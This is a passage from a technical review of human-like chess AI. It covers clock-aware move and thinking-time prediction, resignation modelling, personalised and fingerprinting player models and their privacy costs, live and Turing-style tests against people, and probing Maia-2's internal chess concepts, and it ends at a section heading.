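Adding the clock improved Otter, Kumar S's model of rapid games, by 2.4 points overall and by at least 2.1 in every rating band. The overall gain is more than three times Dziwniel and Lu's, although rapid players are short of time less often than blitz or bullet players.

Otter's weak baseline probably inflated the benefit of move history and may have inflated this figure too. The paper also describes the clock inputs inconsistently. One passage lists the share of time the mover has left and the size of the increment, while another lists the share left for both players. Dziwniel and Lu's figure is the better guide to how much clock information improves a strong model.

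A result from Siu and Istead supports the smaller figure. They trained UniMaia-Aux, a version of UniMaia, to use written details about the clock. On 25,000 Lichess positions, it matched 54.8% of moves without these details and 55.5% when given the time control, the remaining time and the time taken over the previous move. But on a set of mostly over-the-board games, adding such details lowered its accuracy from 60.9% to 58.7%. Patterns of haste learned from Lichess may not apply to tournament play, where time controls and habits differ. Dziwniel and Lu, who also used only Lichess games, give a similar warning.

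### Predicting how long a person will think

A program that plays human-like moves can still reveal that it is a program by its timing. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 12 million Lichess games and found that people think longer in positions where thinking helps more. It estimated this benefit from how much Stockfish's choice of move improved when the engine searched to depth 15 instead of depth 1. Stronger players matched their thinking time to the benefit more closely. A program that waited a fixed or random time before each move would therefore imitate people poorly.

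Allie predicts one thinking time, in seconds, for each position. Its predictions correlate well with the time people took (*r* = 0.70) but tend to be too short. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the uneven spread of thinking times, since people play most blitz moves in under five seconds. Allie is trained to minimise squared error, which pushes its predictions towards the average. If 80% of players would move after 2 seconds and 20% after 20, the best single prediction is 5.6 seconds, which is typical of neither group. Some of Allie's opponents complained that it thought too long when there was only one reasonable move.

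Dziwniel and Lu's models instead predict a separate distribution of thinking times for each legal move, with a probability for each whole number of seconds from 0 to 120. They can therefore predict a short time for an obvious recapture and a long one for a risky sacrifice in the same position. The clock-aware model's average error was 2.33 seconds when it was given the move the person had played, and 2.43 seconds when it averaged over the moves it predicted as likely. A program that chooses its own moves can use the more accurate method because the move is already known.

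The clock makes a much bigger difference. Without it, the average error was 3.45 seconds. The table compares people's average thinking times with the two models' predictions.

| Share of starting time left | People | Clock-aware | Clock-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 5.2 s |
| 20–50% | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 5.5 s |
| 5–20% | 2.4 s | 2.5 s | 4.2 s |
| Under 5% | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 3.1 s |

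With nine seconds left and no increment, a program that took 3.1 seconds per move would run out of time after about three moves. At 1.3 seconds per move, it would last about seven. The human figure of 1.2 seconds is approximate because the Lichess database records clocks in whole seconds, which is coarse for moves this fast.

### Predicting when a person will resign

Most players give up a hopeless game before checkmate. Allie treats resignation as a possible move. It resigns if it gives resignation a higher probability than any legal move and its value forecast for the game is below −0.9, which is close to certain defeat. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player did and in 0.1% of those where the human played on.

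Even that small second figure matters because resignations are rare, making up about 0.5% of Dziwniel and Lu's test positions. If they were equally rare in Allie's games, nearly one in five of its resignations would come when the person would have played on.

The clock also affects resignation, since a player who is losing on the board may play on if the opponent has two seconds left. In Dziwniel and Lu's matched pair of models, 29% of the clock-aware model's predicted resignations were correct, compared with 20% for the clock-blind one, but the clock-aware model predicted 45% of the actual resignations and the clock-blind one 50%. These figures are hard to compare with Allie's, which look much better, because the test positions and the rules for counting a resignation differ. The clock-aware model also predicted 64.9% of game results correctly, compared with 60.8% for the clock-blind one,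 largely because of games decided by the clock.

Siu and Istead compared how well UniMaia-Aux and Allie predict resignations, using a weighted F1 score, which penalizes both missed resignations and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On Lichess games, UniMaia-Aux scored 0.73 and Allie 0.64. On the set of mostly over-the-board games, UniMaia-Aux scored 0.66 and Allie 0.09. Allie's training games were all online blitz, and people may well resign at different moments in tournaments.

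Allie's opponents on Lichess disagreed about its resignations. A player rated 1640 wrote that it resigned exactly when a human would, while one rated 1940 had never got it to resign. Dziwniel and Lu have not yet tested their model against people. They caution that matching human moves and timing more closely may not make an opponent seem more real, because players may judge it by a few noticeable moments.

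## Modelling one particular player

Two players rated 1700 can prefer different openings and make different kinds of mistakes, but a model that distinguishes players only by rating makes the same predictions for both. A personal model, trained on one player's games, could stand in for a particular opponent or show a teacher which mistakes a pupil tends to make.

### Fine-tuning Maia on one player's games

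The most direct method is fine-tuning, which continues a network's training on new data. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, fine-tuned Maia separately for each of 400 Lichess players who had played at least 20,000 games. They always started from Maia 1900, because the choice of starting network made little difference, and let training change every layer. They also used smaller samples of less active players to find out how many games the method needs. The table gives move-matching accuracy after the first 10 plies.

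| Games by the player | Closest Maia network | Fine-tuned Maia |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 games made the predictions worse, probably because the network learned chance patterns in the small sample. Fine-tuning began to help at 5,000 games. It improved the prediction of blunders as well as good moves. The advantage lasted deep into the game, where almost no position had occurred in the player's training games, so memorised openings can't explain it. Early attempts to model grandmasters improved predictions less.

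### Recognising players by their moves

The same models can also identify players from their games. The researchers ran all 400 models on 100 games by an unnamed player and picked the one that matched the most moves. It belonged to the right player 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 95% when they left out the first 10 plies of each game, and to 55% when they left out the first 30.

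A personal model is only about five percentage points more accurate on its own player than on others, but over many moves this is enough to identify the player. Over 3,000 moves, a model that matches 55% gets about 1,650 right, and one that matches 50% gets about 1,500. Chance typically shifts each total by only about 27, so a wrong model rarely scores higher than the right one. Blunders alone were enough to identify 98.9% of the players. That is only two or three more people than with all moves, but it shows that players make distinctive mistakes.

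This method needs a separate network and thousands of games for every candidate. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, instead trained one network to turn each game into a list of 512 numbers. Training makes lists from the same player's games more alike than lists from different players' games. The average of a player's lists serves as a fingerprint, and the program names the candidate whose fingerprint is closest to the unknown player's. It needs 100 games from each candidate and 100 from the unknown player, and it works equally well for people whose games were not used in training.

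| Candidates | Moves used | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2,844 very active players | Whole games | 98% |
| 2,844 very active players | From move 15 | 86% |
| 41,184 players | From move 15 | 54% |
| 2,157 high-ranked players | From move 15 | 31% |

Openings account for much of the network's 98% accuracy in identifying players, since a crude program that compared only opening moves reached 93%. From move 15 onward, the network identified 86% of players while a similar program identified 24%, which is better evidence that people have a personal way of choosing moves. Differences in strength don't explain the network's accuracy, because it still identified 93% of players when all the candidates were rated close to 1900.

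*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that both identifies players and predicts their moves, unlike the fingerprint network, which cannot play chess. It gives each of 47,864 players a list of 256 numbers that adjusts a shared network. From 100 games, the system identified 94.4% of the players tested. It matched 59.0% of players' moves on average, compared with 54.4% for the same network without personal adjustment.

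### Maia4All: 20 games instead of 5,000

*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which takes about 1,000 hours. Its system, Maia4All, can adapt to a new player from about 20 games. Maia4All builds on Maia-2, which has one embedding for each of 11 rating bands.

The first step is to enrich Maia-2 with prototypes, the 100 most active blitz players in each rating band. Each of these 1,100 players gets a separate embedding, which starts as a copy of the one for their band. Training then adjusts the network and the embeddings together on the prototypes' games. Because the network has to distinguish 1,100 players, it becomes more responsive to small differences between embeddings.

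The next step matches a new player to the prototypes. A second network has learned to recognise which prototype played a given set of moves. When it receives the new player's moves, it gives each prototype a weight for similarity. The weighted average of the closest prototypes' embeddings becomes the new player's starting point:

$$\mathbf{e}_{\text{new}} = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

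In the last step, calibration, the researchers freeze the main network and adjust only the 128 numbers in **e**<sub>new</sub>, so that the model gives higher probabilities to the moves the new player made. Adjusting the whole network worked slightly better with 500 games but slightly worse with 20.

The test used 2,048 later positions from each of 110 new players. Perplexity in the table is *e* raised to the average logarithmic penalty, so lower is better. A perplexity of 4.30 means that the model typically gave the player's move a probability of 1/4.30, or about 23%.

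| Model | Accuracy, 20 games | Perplexity, 20 games | Accuracy, 500 games | Perplexity, 500 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, closest network | 51.3% | 5.45 | 51.3% | 5.45 |
| Maia-2 | 51.5% | 4.53 | 51.5% | 4.53 |
| Maia-2, calibrated directly | 51.9% | 4.50 | 52.0% | 4.49 |
| Maia4All, starting from the rating | 52.5% | 4.42 | 53.1% | 4.31 |
| Maia4All, starting from prototypes | 53.2% | 4.30 | 53.7% | 4.23 |

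All the steps matter. Calibrating Maia-2 without enrichment barely helped, and matching without calibration reached only 51.7%.

Maia4All gains as much from 20 games as fine-tuning did from 5,000, so Tang and colleagues call it 250 times more data-efficient. But fine-tuning only starts to work at 5,000 games. It gained more than five points with 40,000 games, whereas Maia4All gained about two with 500. Maia4All can offer modest personalisation to nearly everyone, though it still depends on prototype players with long game histories.

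### Separating style from strength

A personal embedding may mostly record how strong someone is. Carlson (2026), in *Elo-Disentangled Player-Style Embeddings for Human Chess via a Rating-Conditioned Residual Move Model*, tried to prevent this by modelling only a player's departures from what is typical at their rating. Carlson later renamed the system Matilda. In the original version, the score of move *m* for a given player is

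$$\text{score}(m) = \text{base}(m) + s\sqrt{d}\;\hat{\boldsymbol{\phi}}(m)\cdot\hat{\mathbf{z}}$$

Here base(*m*) comes from a model that receives the players' ratings, **z** is the player's personal list of *d* numbers, and **φ**(*m*) is a list of *d* numbers that describes the move in its position. The hats mean that both lists are scaled to vectors of length 1, and *s* is a learned number. A higher score means a higher probability, and a personal term of 0.2 multiplies a move's odds by *e*<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.22. Carlson froze the base before training **z**, so **z** could improve the predictions only by capturing what the base had missed.

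To test the separation, Carlson tried to predict players' ratings from their personal lists. The lists explained 6% of the variation in ratings in the original version, and in Matilda they explained 12% for club players and 16% for players above 2500. The figure is probably higher for the stronger players because Maia-3, which supplies the base probabilities, is unreliable for ratings above 2600, so **z** captures some differences in strength.

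Random numbers would also pass this test, so the lists also need to contain information about the player, and they do contain a little. When the original version was used to make two lists per player from separate halves of their moves, matching the lists identified the right person among 500 only 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. In Matilda, a personal list lowered the average logarithmic penalty by 1.1% for club players and 0.4% for players rated above 2500, whose move-matching accuracy stayed at 62.8%. The benefit was largest in the opening and disappeared when players had under ten seconds left. A new player's list started to help after about 60 moves, or two games. Starting from prototypes, as Maia4All does, removed that delay, but the lists then explained 48% of the variation in ratings.

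### Letting the human policy choose what to search

Search improves Matilda much more than personal lists do. Stockfish evaluates the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely, and a small network uses the evaluations to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. This concentrates the search on moves a person might consider. Players rated above 2500 chose a move outside the 16 in fewer than 0.2% of the test positions.

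The gain is concentrated among the strongest online players. The logarithmic penalty fell by 0.5% for players rated 2500 to 2600, but by 22% above 3000, where accuracy rose from 61.1% to 68.4%. A version without the engine's evaluations gained only about 0.5% among players above 2800. The evaluations helped most when the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake and the player chose the engine's move instead. When the player chose some other move, the evaluations made the predictions slightly worse.

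Carlson's original paper reported a rise in accuracy from 57% to 68% across all ratings. But that version added the person's actual move to the list of candidates during training, which may have taught the network to spot it. Matilda never does this, so the later figures are more reliable. Its accuracy over the widest range of ratings is 61.5%, compared with 61.0% for Maia-3.

Cheaters could also inflate the gain above 3000, since they play the engine's moves. Carlson excluded bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged, which made up at least three quarters of the raw data at that level, but some undetected cheaters may remain.

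A replication in Go makes cheating a less likely explanation. Carlson replaced Maia-3 with a network that imitates human Go players and Stockfish with the Go engine KataGo. Search lowered the penalty by 1.8% for professional games from 2014–15, before superhuman Go engines existed, and by 2.2% for games from 2025. Professionals evidently found such moves by calculation, without learning them from engines. Search made no measurable difference for strong amateurs, but Carlson searched their positions less deeply, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. Personal lists did not help in Go, perhaps because there were only three training games for each professional.

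### Sparring partners, coaches and cheat detection

A personal model could let someone practise against a named opponent before playing them. The evidence that such models work is strongest for active amateurs. Grandmasters are harder to tell apart because they know many types of position and often agree on the best move. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, fitted Maia-2 to each of 16 leading players of the past, which raised its average accuracy in predicting their moves only from 45.0% to 45.5%. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, trained a separate model of each of ten current grandmasters. Each model matched about 48% of its own player's moves, while the models of the other nine matched about 47% of that player's moves.

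Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that accuracy, the share of moves predicted correctly, is a poor measure of style, and they compare the overall mix of moves instead. By their measure, adding search brought the models closer to the players, even though accuracy fell to 26.3%. They acknowledge that search may simply have smoothed out the differences. A model that misses about three moves in four is hard to recommend to someone preparing for a particular opponent.

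Coaching may suit personal models better. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest looking for blunders that the personal model predicts with higher probability than the ordinary Maia does. The pupil is especially prone to these mistakes, but other players at a similar level tend to avoid them, so the pupil can probably learn to avoid them too. The pupil can also consent to the analysis and supply the games.

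For cheat detection, *Chess Signatures of Play* defines a player's style as a probability distribution over whole games, so a change of style can be tested statistically. A site could flag an account whose moves stop resembling its owner's, or recognise a banned player who returns under a new name. But identification needs many games. Given only 10 games without their first 10 plies, the fine-tuned models named the right player 47% of the time, and a cheat may need help with just a few moves. A mismatch can therefore justify investigating an account but not banning it. Cheats could also use personal models to choose moves that look human.

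### The privacy cost

Players can be identified without their consent because Lichess publishes their games. Anyone who can match playing styles can link a player's private account to their public one and learn when they are online or which openings they are secretly testing. Given about 20 games, Maia4All's matching network picked the right player out of 1,100 prototype players 89% of the time, though it had trained on long histories of those players' games.

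Changing openings makes players somewhat harder to identify, but they must give up the ones they usually play. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues divided individual players' games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, each player's two fingerprints were as far apart as those of different people. The researchers also warn that fingerprints might reveal traits such as gender or nationality, though they did not test this.

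A site could coach willing pupils without keeping a searchable collection of the playing styles that identify its players. It could build personal models only on request and keep them private. Pupils would keep most of the benefit, but outsiders could still analyse the public games.

### What stays unpredictable

Even the best models of individual players fail to predict about two moves in five. The accuracy of Omi and colleagues' system ranged from 45% for the least predictable player to 69% for the most predictable. An unknown share of the errors is unavoidable, because people don't always choose the same move when a position recurs.

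Better general models may also leave less for personal ones to add. Maia-3 matches 57% of moves on its own test without knowing who is playing, about the same share as the fine-tuned Maias matched on theirs after training on tens of thousands of games. Adding Carlson's personal lists to Maia-3 helped very little, but each list contains only 32 numbers, and a larger personal model might help more.

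## Testing the model against human opponents

When researchers test a model on recorded games, every position comes from moves that people played. If the model predicts a strange move, the test continues with the next position from the human game. In a live game, the model has to play on from the position its strange move creates.

Small flaws can therefore matter more in play than in a test. Suppose one in 100 of a program's moves is one no person would play, and the game stays unusual afterwards. These moves lower move-matching accuracy by at most one percentage point. But a 40-move game has a 33% chance of containing such a move, and on average about 17% of the program's moves come after one, in positions unlike those it learned from.

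*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested Maia in unusual positions by teaming it with Leela against Stockfish and choosing each move at random from their two recommendations. Maia still preferred captures and checks more than Leela did and played fewer moves on the edges of the board, both known human biases. It did not show the human reluctance to retreat. These results are mildly reassuring, but they compare Maia with an engine, not with people in the same positions.

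Prediction tests also can't show whether people take a program for a person, or whether they enjoy playing it.

### Allie's trial on Lichess

Zhang and colleagues put Allie on Lichess for several weeks and collected 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people, rated from about 1000 to 2600. The volunteers knew they were playing a bot. Lichess' recruiting post, *Play against @AllieTheChessBot, yet another human-like chess bot*, asked them to complete three games each because the researchers changed the program's configuration after every game. Allie accepted only casual games, which don't affect a player's rating.

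The trial compared four configurations of Allie. One sampled moves from the policy for the opponent's rating. Another always played the most likely move for a player rated 2500, to measure the network's strength without search. The other two added search, one of fixed length and one adaptive. The trial also included the Maia network closest to each opponent's rating.

The table shows the gap in Elo points between each program's strength and its opponents', and each program's performance rating against the weakest and strongest groups of opponents.

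| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, sampling | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Maia, closest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, most likely move at 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |

By the Elo formula, a program 49 points stronger than its opponent has an expected score of

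$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-49/400}} \approx 0.57$$

so the average gap for adaptive search is equivalent to scoring 57%, or 43% if the program is the weaker side. Few people would notice that over a handful of games. The version that always played the most likely move had the same setting for everyone, so its large average gap was to be expected. Its results against the strongest group are more informative: even when set to 2500, it performed about 240 points below that level.

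These results differ greatly from those on recorded games. Adaptive search had raised Allie's move-matching accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but against 2500-rated players it made a difference of 392 Elo points. Allie without search predicted human moves about four percentage points more accurately than Maia, yet it matched its opponents' strength only slightly better. Against players above 2400, it scored 11.1% and Maia 12.5%. The accuracy figures would therefore have been little help in choosing a practice opponent for a strong player.

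### What the average gap can hide

To compute the gap, Zhang and colleagues sorted the opponents into 200-point rating bands. For each band, they calculated the program's performance rating by taking the opponents' average rating and adding the difference that FIDE's official table assigns to the program's score. A score of 50% adds nothing, and 75% adds 193 points. The gap is the absolute difference between the performance rating and the opponents' average, and the researchers averaged the gaps across the bands.

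The average gap ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether a program is too strong or too weak. With adaptive search, Allie performed nearly 100 points above players rated around 1100, close to its largest gap at any rating. Sampling without search reduced the gap for that group to 34 points. Adaptive search therefore gave the best results overall, but not for beginners. Errors can also cancel within a rating band if the program is too strong for the players at the bottom and too weak for those at the top.

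Some of the 49-point gap is probably also due to chance. If the games were spread evenly across the five programs and eight bands, each combination had about 187 games. With that many games, a performance rating near 50% has a standard error of about 25 points, so even a perfectly matched program would show an average gap of about 20. The advantage of adaptive search over fixed search is therefore less certain than its advantage over the versions without search.

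Even a gap of zero would not show that a program plays like a person. The players were also volunteers in casual games, and they may have experimented more than they would have in rated games.

### What the players said

After each game, a chat message invited the player to answer a survey. Of those who had played Allie, 28.9% strongly agreed that their opponent played like a human, compared with 24.8% for Maia. For enjoyment, the figures were 38.6% for Allie and 27.5% for Maia. With 500 answers for each program, chance could easily explain the four-point difference in how human the play seemed, but not the 11-point difference in enjoyment.

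Some players praised the quality of Allie's mistakes. One rated 1139 had seen Lichess's weakened Stockfish give up its queen for no reason, and wrote that Allie didn't do this and that a novice might instead miss an obvious fork. But a player rated 2038 complained that Allie lost a piece out of nowhere, through a bad sacrifice rather than a missed tactic. Another, rated 2004, found it odd that Allie was willing to trade pieces when it was a piece down, since trades usually help the side that is ahead, but admitted that they would probably have suspected nothing in a normal game.

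Many players complained about Allie's blunders late in the game. On recorded games, however, Allie's predictions become more accurate as the game goes on, especially near the end. Zhang and colleagues suspect that players judged Allie differently because they knew it was a bot. Both observations could also be correct, because late positions contain many obvious moves, which raise the average accuracy, while a single bad endgame move can decide the result and stick in the opponent's memory.

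The researchers concluded that the next step should be a proper Turing test, in which players don't know whether their opponent is a person of similar strength or a program.

### Can players tell a program from a person?

Alan Turing's first version of his imitation game, from 1948, used chess. The judge plays against a machine and a human and has to work out which is which. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) recounts that Turing wanted the human to be "a rather poor" player, and argues that this made the human more comparable to the machine.

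For *Turing Tests in Chess* (2024), Eisma, Koerts and de Winter ran a modern version in Delft with 24 players, whose average rating was equivalent to 1564 in Lichess blitz. Each played eight five-minute games, two against each of four opponents: a man rated about 1136, the Maia network modeled on 1100-rated players, full-strength Stockfish, and Stockfish at skill level 4 of 20. At level 4, Stockfish sometimes deliberately plays a lower-ranked move.

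The games began at move 10 from roughly equal positions, which made most opening knowledge irrelevant. The experimenter entered every reply after about 10 seconds, so players couldn't use timing to tell humans from engines. Since Lichess bans engine help on ordinary accounts, all four opponents played through a single account labelled as a bot. The players knew that the mix of humans and engines might vary, and after each game they said whether they thought they had faced a human or an engine.

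| Opponent | Judged human | Judged engine | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 34 | 14 | 71% |
| Maia 1100 | 33 | 15 | 31% |
| Weakened Stockfish | 18 | 30 | 63% |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 12 | 36 | 75% |

The players took Maia for a human almost exactly as often as they did the real person. Their judgements of these two opponents were right 51% of the time, no better than chance. But they judged each opponent only 48 times, so the true rates at which players take the two for human could differ by 15 points or more.

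Mistakes were the main reason players gave for thinking an opponent was human. This reasoning helped them identify the real person, but it also led them to mistake Maia for one. Some made the same error with the weakened Stockfish because it missed checkmates and played imprecise moves. Other players thought the person was an engine because he made simple mistakes that they expected from a low-level engine. Great precision was a better clue, and players usually recognized the full-strength Stockfish by it. They used words such as "strange" and "weird" most often when facing the weakened version. Players were about equally confident in their guesses about every opponent, although their guesses were right between 31% and 75% of the time, depending on the opponent.

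Stronger players tended to be better at recognising full-strength Stockfish but were more likely to take Maia for a person, though neither correlation was statistically significant. Eisma and colleagues suggest that strong players thought Maia's moves looked human and didn't realise that an engine could play that way.

Maia may have passed for human because it played weakly. Maia and the person were both weaker than most of the players and usually lost, while both versions of Stockfish usually won. A player who called every strong opponent an engine and every weak one a human would have produced much the same table. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend matching everyone's strength in future tests. Their result shows that a weak model trained on human moves can pass for a weak human when the clock is hidden, but not that its style is indistinguishable from a person's.

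*Can You Tell if You're Playing a Bot?* describes a small, informal experiment on Chess.com that left in more of the other clues. Five people played three five-minute games each, without being told that one of their opponents was a Maia network trained on players rated about 1500 to 1600. Afterwards they had to pick out the bot, and 73% of the guesses were correct. That figure fits 11 correct labels out of 15, which would mean that three of the five found the bot. Random picking would get about 56% of the labels right.

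The most useful clues came from how the bot handled the clock and lost positions, rather than from its moves. One player observed that it lost on time while a piece ahead and never resigned, and another that it didn't speed up when its clock ran low. The failure to speed up was partly due to the organiser relaying the moves by hand. Maia also allowed a checkmate in one move, once while a queen ahead. One player thought this proved it was human, since even a weak bot would try to survive longer, while another correctly took it as a sign of a bot. People also mistook each other for bots, in one case because a player had found a good but natural rook move in five seconds.

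The Maia team has collected guesses on a larger scale. According to the University of Toronto, the team planned a "chess Turing test" early in the project. In October 2024 it launched Bot-or-Not, where visitors look through a game and guess which player was the bot (Maia Chess, 2024). CSSLab still offered it when Maia-3 came out in May 2026, but the Maia Chess site lists no paper on its results. The test also differs slightly from playing against the bot, because a spectator can't set traps for it or feel how it reacts under pressure.

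### How to judge a human-like opponent

It makes sense to test prediction first, because this takes little effort and quickly rules out bad models. The test games should come from after the training data ends and cover every level that the program offers. Testers must then compare the model's score with those of its best rivals. Maia-3, Allie and the clock-aware model by Dziwniel and Lu all do well on this test, while engines fail it.

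The next check is whether moves sampled from the model match the centipawn losses and blunder rates of people at the same rating. Dziwniel and Lu's model matches people's average losses in recorded positions. The comparison should then be repeated on whole games the program has played, to find out whether its errors build up. The complaints about Allie's lost pieces suggest this is worth doing even for a model that predicts human moves well.

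Testing a model's strength requires playing it against people in every rating band and reporting whether it was too strong or too weak in each. If the pass mark is a gap of under 100 rating points, which corresponds to a score of at most 64% for the stronger side, Allie with adaptive search passes in casual blitz, though only narrowly against beginners. Maia fails against strong players, as does Allie without search. Monroe and colleagues evaluated Maia-3's human-likeness on recorded games, which can't show how well it matches an opponent's strength. Marcus's comparison suggests that Maia-3 is too strong at low settings.

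The program should control its own clock and decide when to resign. Dziwniel and Lu's model closely matches people's average thinking times on recorded games, while Allie is only partly successful because it pauses over obvious moves. Maia-3 doesn't predict thinking times. Players do pay attention to the clock. When Frisoni and colleagues asked 50 players, arbiters and other experts what makes a player recognisable, some named time management.

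In the last test, players should face people and programs of equal strength, all moving with natural timing, without being told which are which. They should then be asked whether each opponent was human and whether they enjoyed the game. The original Maia has passed only the easier version in Delft, and neither Allie nor Maia-3 has a published result of this kind. A convincing test would also have to be much larger. If players call real people human 70% of the time and a program human 60% of the time, detecting the difference reliably takes about 350 judgements of each, seven times as many as Eisma and colleagues collected.

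## Checking what a model knows when it plays badly

At its lowest rating setting, Maia-2 may leave a knight to be captured in a position where the same network, set to 2000, saves it. A person who makes this mistake may have missed the attack, or may have seen it and given it too little weight. The model's moves alone don't show which case its error resembles. This hardly matters when the model is used as an opponent, but it matters to a teacher who uses it as a stand-in for a pupil, because pupils who can't see threats need different lessons from those who see them but underestimate them.

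Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), some of whom had helped to build Maia-2, examined the network in *Playing Dumb* to find out why it plays worse at low ratings. Its internal numbers might contain less information about things such as threats at those ratings, or the information might still be there but have less influence on the move. Their evidence favours the second explanation, at least for simple facts about the board.

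### Positions where the rating changes the move

The researchers ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at each of its 11 rating settings, giving both players the same rating. They kept the positions where Maia-2 chose a wrong move at every setting below some rating and Stockfish's best move from that rating up. In 1,147,280 of these positions, the move at the lowest setting was a blunder. For each position, the board and the network's weights were the same at every setting, so only the rating can have changed the move.

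This selection leaves out positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every rating, where it is most likely to lack the necessary knowledge altogether.

### Reading concepts from the network

Jiao and colleagues wrote exact rules for 172 chess concepts, each either true or false in a given position. Of these, 128 concern single squares, such as whether the player to move has a piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders. The rest cover topics such as forks, pins, open files and king safety. In 93.6% of the positions, Maia-2's low-rated move failed to deal with at least one concept that its high-rated move handled correctly.

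To find out whether the network represents a concept, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that sees only the network's internal numbers. Maia-2 has two attention blocks, and averaging the tokens after either one gives a list of 1,024 numbers, **z**. The probe estimates the probability that the concept is true as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b)}}$$

where training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. Because a probe can only weigh and add numbers, it can work out little chess for itself, so the information must already be in **z** in an accessible form. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) had used this method to show that many human concepts can be read from AlphaZero, which never saw a human game.

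Each concept was true in half of the probe's positions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes' accuracy averaged 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. It hardly changed with the rating, with a standard deviation across the 11 settings of 0.57 percentage points for the average concept.

These results came from separate probes for each rating, so the network might have stored the same concepts in a different form at each one. To check, the researchers applied every probe to the other ratings without retraining it. Average accuracy was still about 95.5%. Even probes trained at the highest rating and applied to the lowest were right about 93% of the time.

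Maia-2's design makes this stability less surprising. Its convolutional layers process the board before the ratings enter the network, and the attention blocks add to the result instead of replacing it, so a simple concept would disappear at low ratings only if the network had learned to erase it.

Probes can also score well on a network that has had no training, so not all of the 96% can be credited to what Maia-2 learned. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network on the text of chess games and used probes to read the contents of each square. The probes were right 99.6% of the time, but probes on an untrained network of the same design were still right 74.7% of the time. Jiao and colleagues report no such baseline. This makes it harder to say how much Maia-2 knows, but matters less for whether that knowledge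 shrinks at low ratings.

The answer may differ for harder concepts. When Tang and colleagues introduced Maia-2, they probed it for Stockfish's evaluation of middlegame positions, and the probes were more accurate at higher ratings. Probes for whether the player had two bishops or could capture the opponent's queen did not improve with rating. At low ratings, then, Maia-2 seems to represent which pieces are under attack but to be less accurate about who stands better.

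### Retraining only the output layer

Maia-2's last step turns the 1,024 numbers into a score for each move:

$$\text{scores} = W\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$$

The weights *W* and constants **b** are the same at every rating. Jiao and colleagues froze the rest of the network and retrained only this output layer, which contains 8.2% of the parameters. They trained it on positions at all 11 rating settings to choose the best move, which Maia-2 already found at its highest setting.

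They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, using positions where the best move dealt with the concept and the blunder at the lowest setting did not. The table shows how often the network played the best move in new positions of the same kind, and the results of a second experiment that amplified parts of the network's internal activity.

| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | Retrained output layer | Concept features amplified | Random features amplified |
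|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1200 | 14.4% | 82.8% | 42.7% | 16.3% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 85.4% | 57.3% | 45.6% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 87.0% | 69.8% | 62.9% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 88.3% | 81.9% | 78.1% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 91.2% | 90.7% | 89.4% |

The starting figure is only 14.4% because the researchers chose positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at its lowest setting. Retraining closed most of the gap between the low and high settings. At settings where the original Maia-2 chose the wrong move, the blunder rate fell from 52.5% to 8.0%.

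General improvement at chess doesn't explain the new output layers' results. The researchers tested each layer on positions selected for the other concepts, and on average the layers did worse there than the original Maia-2 in every rating band except the lowest.

The layers might also have learned a special correction for the numbers Maia-2 produces at low ratings. To test this, the researchers trained new layers at the highest setting only. These still found 80.0% of the best moves in the lowest band, and in every band they came within 2.9 points of the layers trained at all settings. Since the original output layer already chose the right moves at the highest setting, this training must mainly have strengthened the choices that layer already made.

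The poor results on other concepts also reveal a weakness in the experiment. The layer for an attacked piece on e5 is trained only on positions where that piece is the problem, and the answer is usually to move or defend it. The layer can learn to favour such moves even if the threat is not the most important thing on the board. Similarly, a pupil who finds the right move after a coach points to the knight on e5 understands the threat, but might not notice it unprompted in a game.

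The retrained layer was also taught the right answers, and it has nearly two million weights to learn them with. It cannot use information that is missing from **z**, so the values of **z** at low rating settings must contain enough to pick out the best move once the relevant concept is known. That doesn't mean Maia-2 was close to playing that move. The experiment also doesn't show where the rating normally takes effect, but the original output layer is the same at every setting, so the difference must arise earlier, in the attention blocks.

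### Amplifying a concept inside the network

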